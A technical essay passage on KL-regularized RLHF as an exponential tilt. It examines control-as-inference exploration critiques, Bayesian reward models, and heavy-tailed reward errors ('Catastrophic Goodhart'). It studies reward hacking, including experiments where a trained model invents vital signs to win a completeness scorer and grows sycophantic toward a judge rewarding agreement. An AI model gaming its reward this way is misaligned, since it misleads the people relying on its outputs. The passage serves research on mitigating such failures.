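When the reference is far better than the response, the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeler prefers the response, sigmoid(r − r0), is almost exactly exp(r − r0). The tilted optimum at β = 1 is therefore very nearly the base model conditioned on beating a reference that almost nothing beats. O can then be read as the event that a labeler prefers the response to this reference, and a coefficient of 1/n corresponds to n independent labelers who all prefer the response. At β = 0.02, that means 50 labelers all making a choice that each would almost never make. The likelihood is legitimate in principle, but it relies on the Bradley–Terry formula at reward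 gaps too large to check with any realistic set of comparisons.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the sigmoid in a different role, to make training more stable. It replaces the reward with the probability of beating a reference response, averaged over several references. The tilt then exponentiates a probability, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply by it. With a reference of 0 and β = 0.1, responses with rewards of 5 and 10 receive factors that differ by 7%. This is sensible if the score of 10 is a reward model error, but it understates a real difference if the response is that good, since labelers who compared the two directly would prefer it 99.3% of the time.

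### What the agent does not know

A Bayesian posterior normally represents uncertainty about the world. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the posterior in control as inference does not. Their simplest problem has N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives a fixed reward of either 2 or −2, but the agent does not know which. The others give slightly less than 1 (0.999 in the experiments).

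A sensible agent that expects many attempts tries the second action once and then knows what to do. If the two possibilities are equally likely, its expected regret (its total shortfall compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start) is 1.5, because the trial loses 3 half the time. Control as inference instead replaces the unknown reward with its average, 0, before exponentiating. With 100 actions, it tries the second action about once in 270 attempts at β = 1 and once in 2.2 million at β = 0.1.

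| Method | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Optimal exploration | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning (control as inference) | grows in proportion to N, at best |

Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. K-learning keeps the exponential but averages exp(reward/β) over the agent's beliefs. The same calculation makes an agent over-optimistic about a coin flip, but here the optimism helps. At β = 0.1 and N = 100, it leads the agent to try the unknown action about 99% of the time, and one try permanently resolves the uncertainty, whereas a coin flip gives no information about the next flip. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern on a grid whose only worthwhile reward lies behind a long series of slightly penalized moves. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on large grids, but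 soft Q-learning did not, either in exact form or with neural networks.

Tarbouriech and colleagues redefine the optimality variable as a real event, that the truly best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. The agent does not know the best policy, so this event has a probability under its beliefs, which observations can change. Their example is a chain of states with an exit at every state, a tiny penalty for each step forward, and a reward at the far end that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Soft Q-learning steps forward or exits with equal probability at each state, so it takes about 500,000 episodes on average to reach the end of a 20-state chain. An agent that acts on the redefined posterior takes two on average, because once it has stepped forward it is following the plan for the world where the final reward is 1, which is always to continue.

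They first show that an agent acting on this posterior explores efficiently. Computing the posterior exactly is usually intractable, so they derive an approximation called VAPOR, which sets the amount of optimism and randomness separately for each state and action. It reaches the end of the chain in one episode.

Neither critique affects the tilted optimum for a known reward over text, because adding a token to a response has a known effect and anyone with the reward model can compute the score of any response. O'Donoghue and colleagues distinguish controlling a known system from learning to control an unknown one, and concede that algorithms built on control as inference can perform extremely well when exploration is not the bottleneck. Their critique does affect training, which in its standard form has no estimate of how good untried responses might be and no incentive to explore them.

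The critique also applies to a model that uses an unfamiliar tool. Suppose the tool's result is always worth 2 or always worth −2, with equal probability, a safe alternative is worth 1, and the task needs ten calls. Trying the tool once and then using the better option earns 20 in one case and 7 in the other, or 13.5 on average, while always using the safe alternative earns 10. If training includes both kinds of tool, keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and rewards whole transcripts, the optimum at a small β includes this experiment, because the value of the first call averages over what the model could do after seeing the result. The KL-regularized problem can therefore produce exploration within a transcript, but this exploration comes from the model of the environment, not from the optimality variable.

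### A posterior over rewards

A serious Bayesian would first apply inference to the reward, which developers estimate from noisy choices. Those choices are real data, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives them a real likelihood. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, point out that a standard reward model gives each response a single score with no measure of uncertainty. Their model builds the reward from non-negative factors, with a prior that favors using few of them, and infers distributions for both the factors in each response and the weight of each factor. The prior is meant to suppress incidental features such as length. In their experiments, the model reduced over-optimization and held up better on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives.

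When the reward is uncertain, reading it as a likelihood gives a different response distribution from maximizing expected J. J is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior on rewards equals its value at the mean reward, and a developer who wants the highest expected J tilts by that mean. Treating O as a literal event requires averaging exp(r/β) instead, which gives responses with uncertain rewards more weight than their mean rewards would.

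That second average also has the defect of depending on a constant that the data cannot determine. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, one giving A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 1 and the other giving 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the averaged factors favor C over A by 11.4 to 1. Adding 1 to all three rewards in the second function changes none of the choices it predicts, but the averaged factors then favor C over A by 15.4 to 1. The tilt by the mean reward does not change, so the likelihood reading has this defect and the decision reading does not.

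Even a full posterior over rewards accounts only for the errors that its model allows. If labelers consistently prefer longer answers for no good reason, and the model doesn't include this bias, more comparisons concentrate the posterior on rewards that wrongly favor length.

### When the evidence is wrong

If the measured reward is the true value of a response plus an error, the tilt factor is exp(true value/β) times exp(error/β), so an error counts as evidence just as much as an equal amount of real quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis of when to build preferences into training, also treats RLHF as an exponential tilt and finds that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

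The KL penalty limits the damage only if large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. It proves that for any such reward, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the base model below any chosen level. The policy makes rewards above t slightly more common and otherwise follows the base model. Suppose the base model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the policy raises this probability to 10/t:

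| t | Base model's probability above t | Policy's probability above t | Gain in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks toward zero. If the probability fell as exp(−t) instead, the same construction would give a gain of about 10 at a divergence of about 10 nats for either value of t. When the true value of responses has light tails, a policy this close to the base model has almost the same average true value, so nearly all of the gain comes from error in the reward.

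The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, and the tilted optimum may not be one of them. For the worthless one-in-a-million response that the reward model scores at 1,000, the optimum at β = 1 gives that response practically every time. Its divergence is 13.8 nats, which a developer would notice. If the divergence is limited to 0.08 nats, β is about 108 and the optimal policy still gives the response 1% of the time, but the divergence is too small to reveal the failure.

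Light tails help if the errors are also independent of true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that in this case, provided true quality has no upper limit, the optimum's true value grows without limit as β falls. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true quality is a standard Gaussian, and the reward model makes random errors with a variance of 4 on responses with a quality between −1 and 1 and no errors on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to overrated middling responses, whose true quality never exceeds 1. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but it is 1.)

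The paper's tests found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model were close to Gaussian. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found some that scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but they were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.02 at a divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of possible sequences. A language model also has a finite set of responses, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though a few very large errors have the same effect in practice.

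Later work either rules out the problem by assumption or changes the penalty. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with an imperfect reward model but assumes light-tailed noise. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses far more heavily. The policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 4.6 nats. For a broad class of rewards, the Rényi penalty keeps the gain in reward finite at any fixed divergence budget. The optimum is then a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential tilt, so it no longer resembles Bayes' rule.

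A different approach is to correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy moves toward a wrong target without correcting that target. Envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula and colleagues proposed in October 2026, selects the responses whose true rewards a developer should pay experts to judge.

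The method selects responses for experts so as to keep the coverage factor in its regret bound small. It assumes that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within a fixed distance of the proxy reward. For each response, it takes the highest probability that any policy tilted by a reward in this range would assign. These maxima form the envelope, and rescaling them to sum to one gives the sampling distribution that minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.1% after training on the proxy reward, which may underrate it by up to 5 relative to other responses. At β = 1 its envelope value is 13%, so experts see it far more often than they would under ordinary sampling. Rejection sampling from the model trained on the proxy reward can produce draws from the rescaled envelope.

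In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a larger model scored the notes for completeness. The scorer rewarded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. The team used another model to rewrite the scorer's instructions based on reference ratings of eight notes, then trained the Qwen model with direct preference optimization.

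| After 128 training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight notes from the base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The second experiment tests the formula more directly. A 27-billion-parameter model answers trivia questions after the user has endorsed a wrong answer. The experiment restricts the model to the correct answer and the user's, so the tilted optimum can be computed exactly. The model alone is wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting it toward a judge that rewards agreement, with β = 0.25, raises the error to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers leaves the error above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already right. The same number of envelope labels reduces the error to 2.1%.

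The method depends on the cheap reward being roughly right, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually cannot verify this. Another language model supplied the reference ratings for the clinical notes, so the experiment shows that the corrected scorer agrees better with that model, but not whether it agrees better with physicians.

### Formula, name and use

None of these objections overturns the formula, whose proofs hold for a mistaken reward as well as for an accurate one.

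The missing event and the saturating likelihood are objections to calling π* a posterior, but the calculation does not depend on that name. In McAlinn and Takanashi's terms, π* is in general a decision posterior. It is a belief posterior in special cases, such as when we condition on an answer that a checker has verified, or when the reward is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive and β = 1.

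The remaining objections are about how the formula is used, and they would apply to any method that optimizes a learned reward. The formula takes r as given. Calling the result a "posterior" can make these problems worse, because it suggests that the calculation already accounts for uncertainty about the reward. Accounting for that uncertainty means changing r before the tilt, through a distribution over rewards or better labels.
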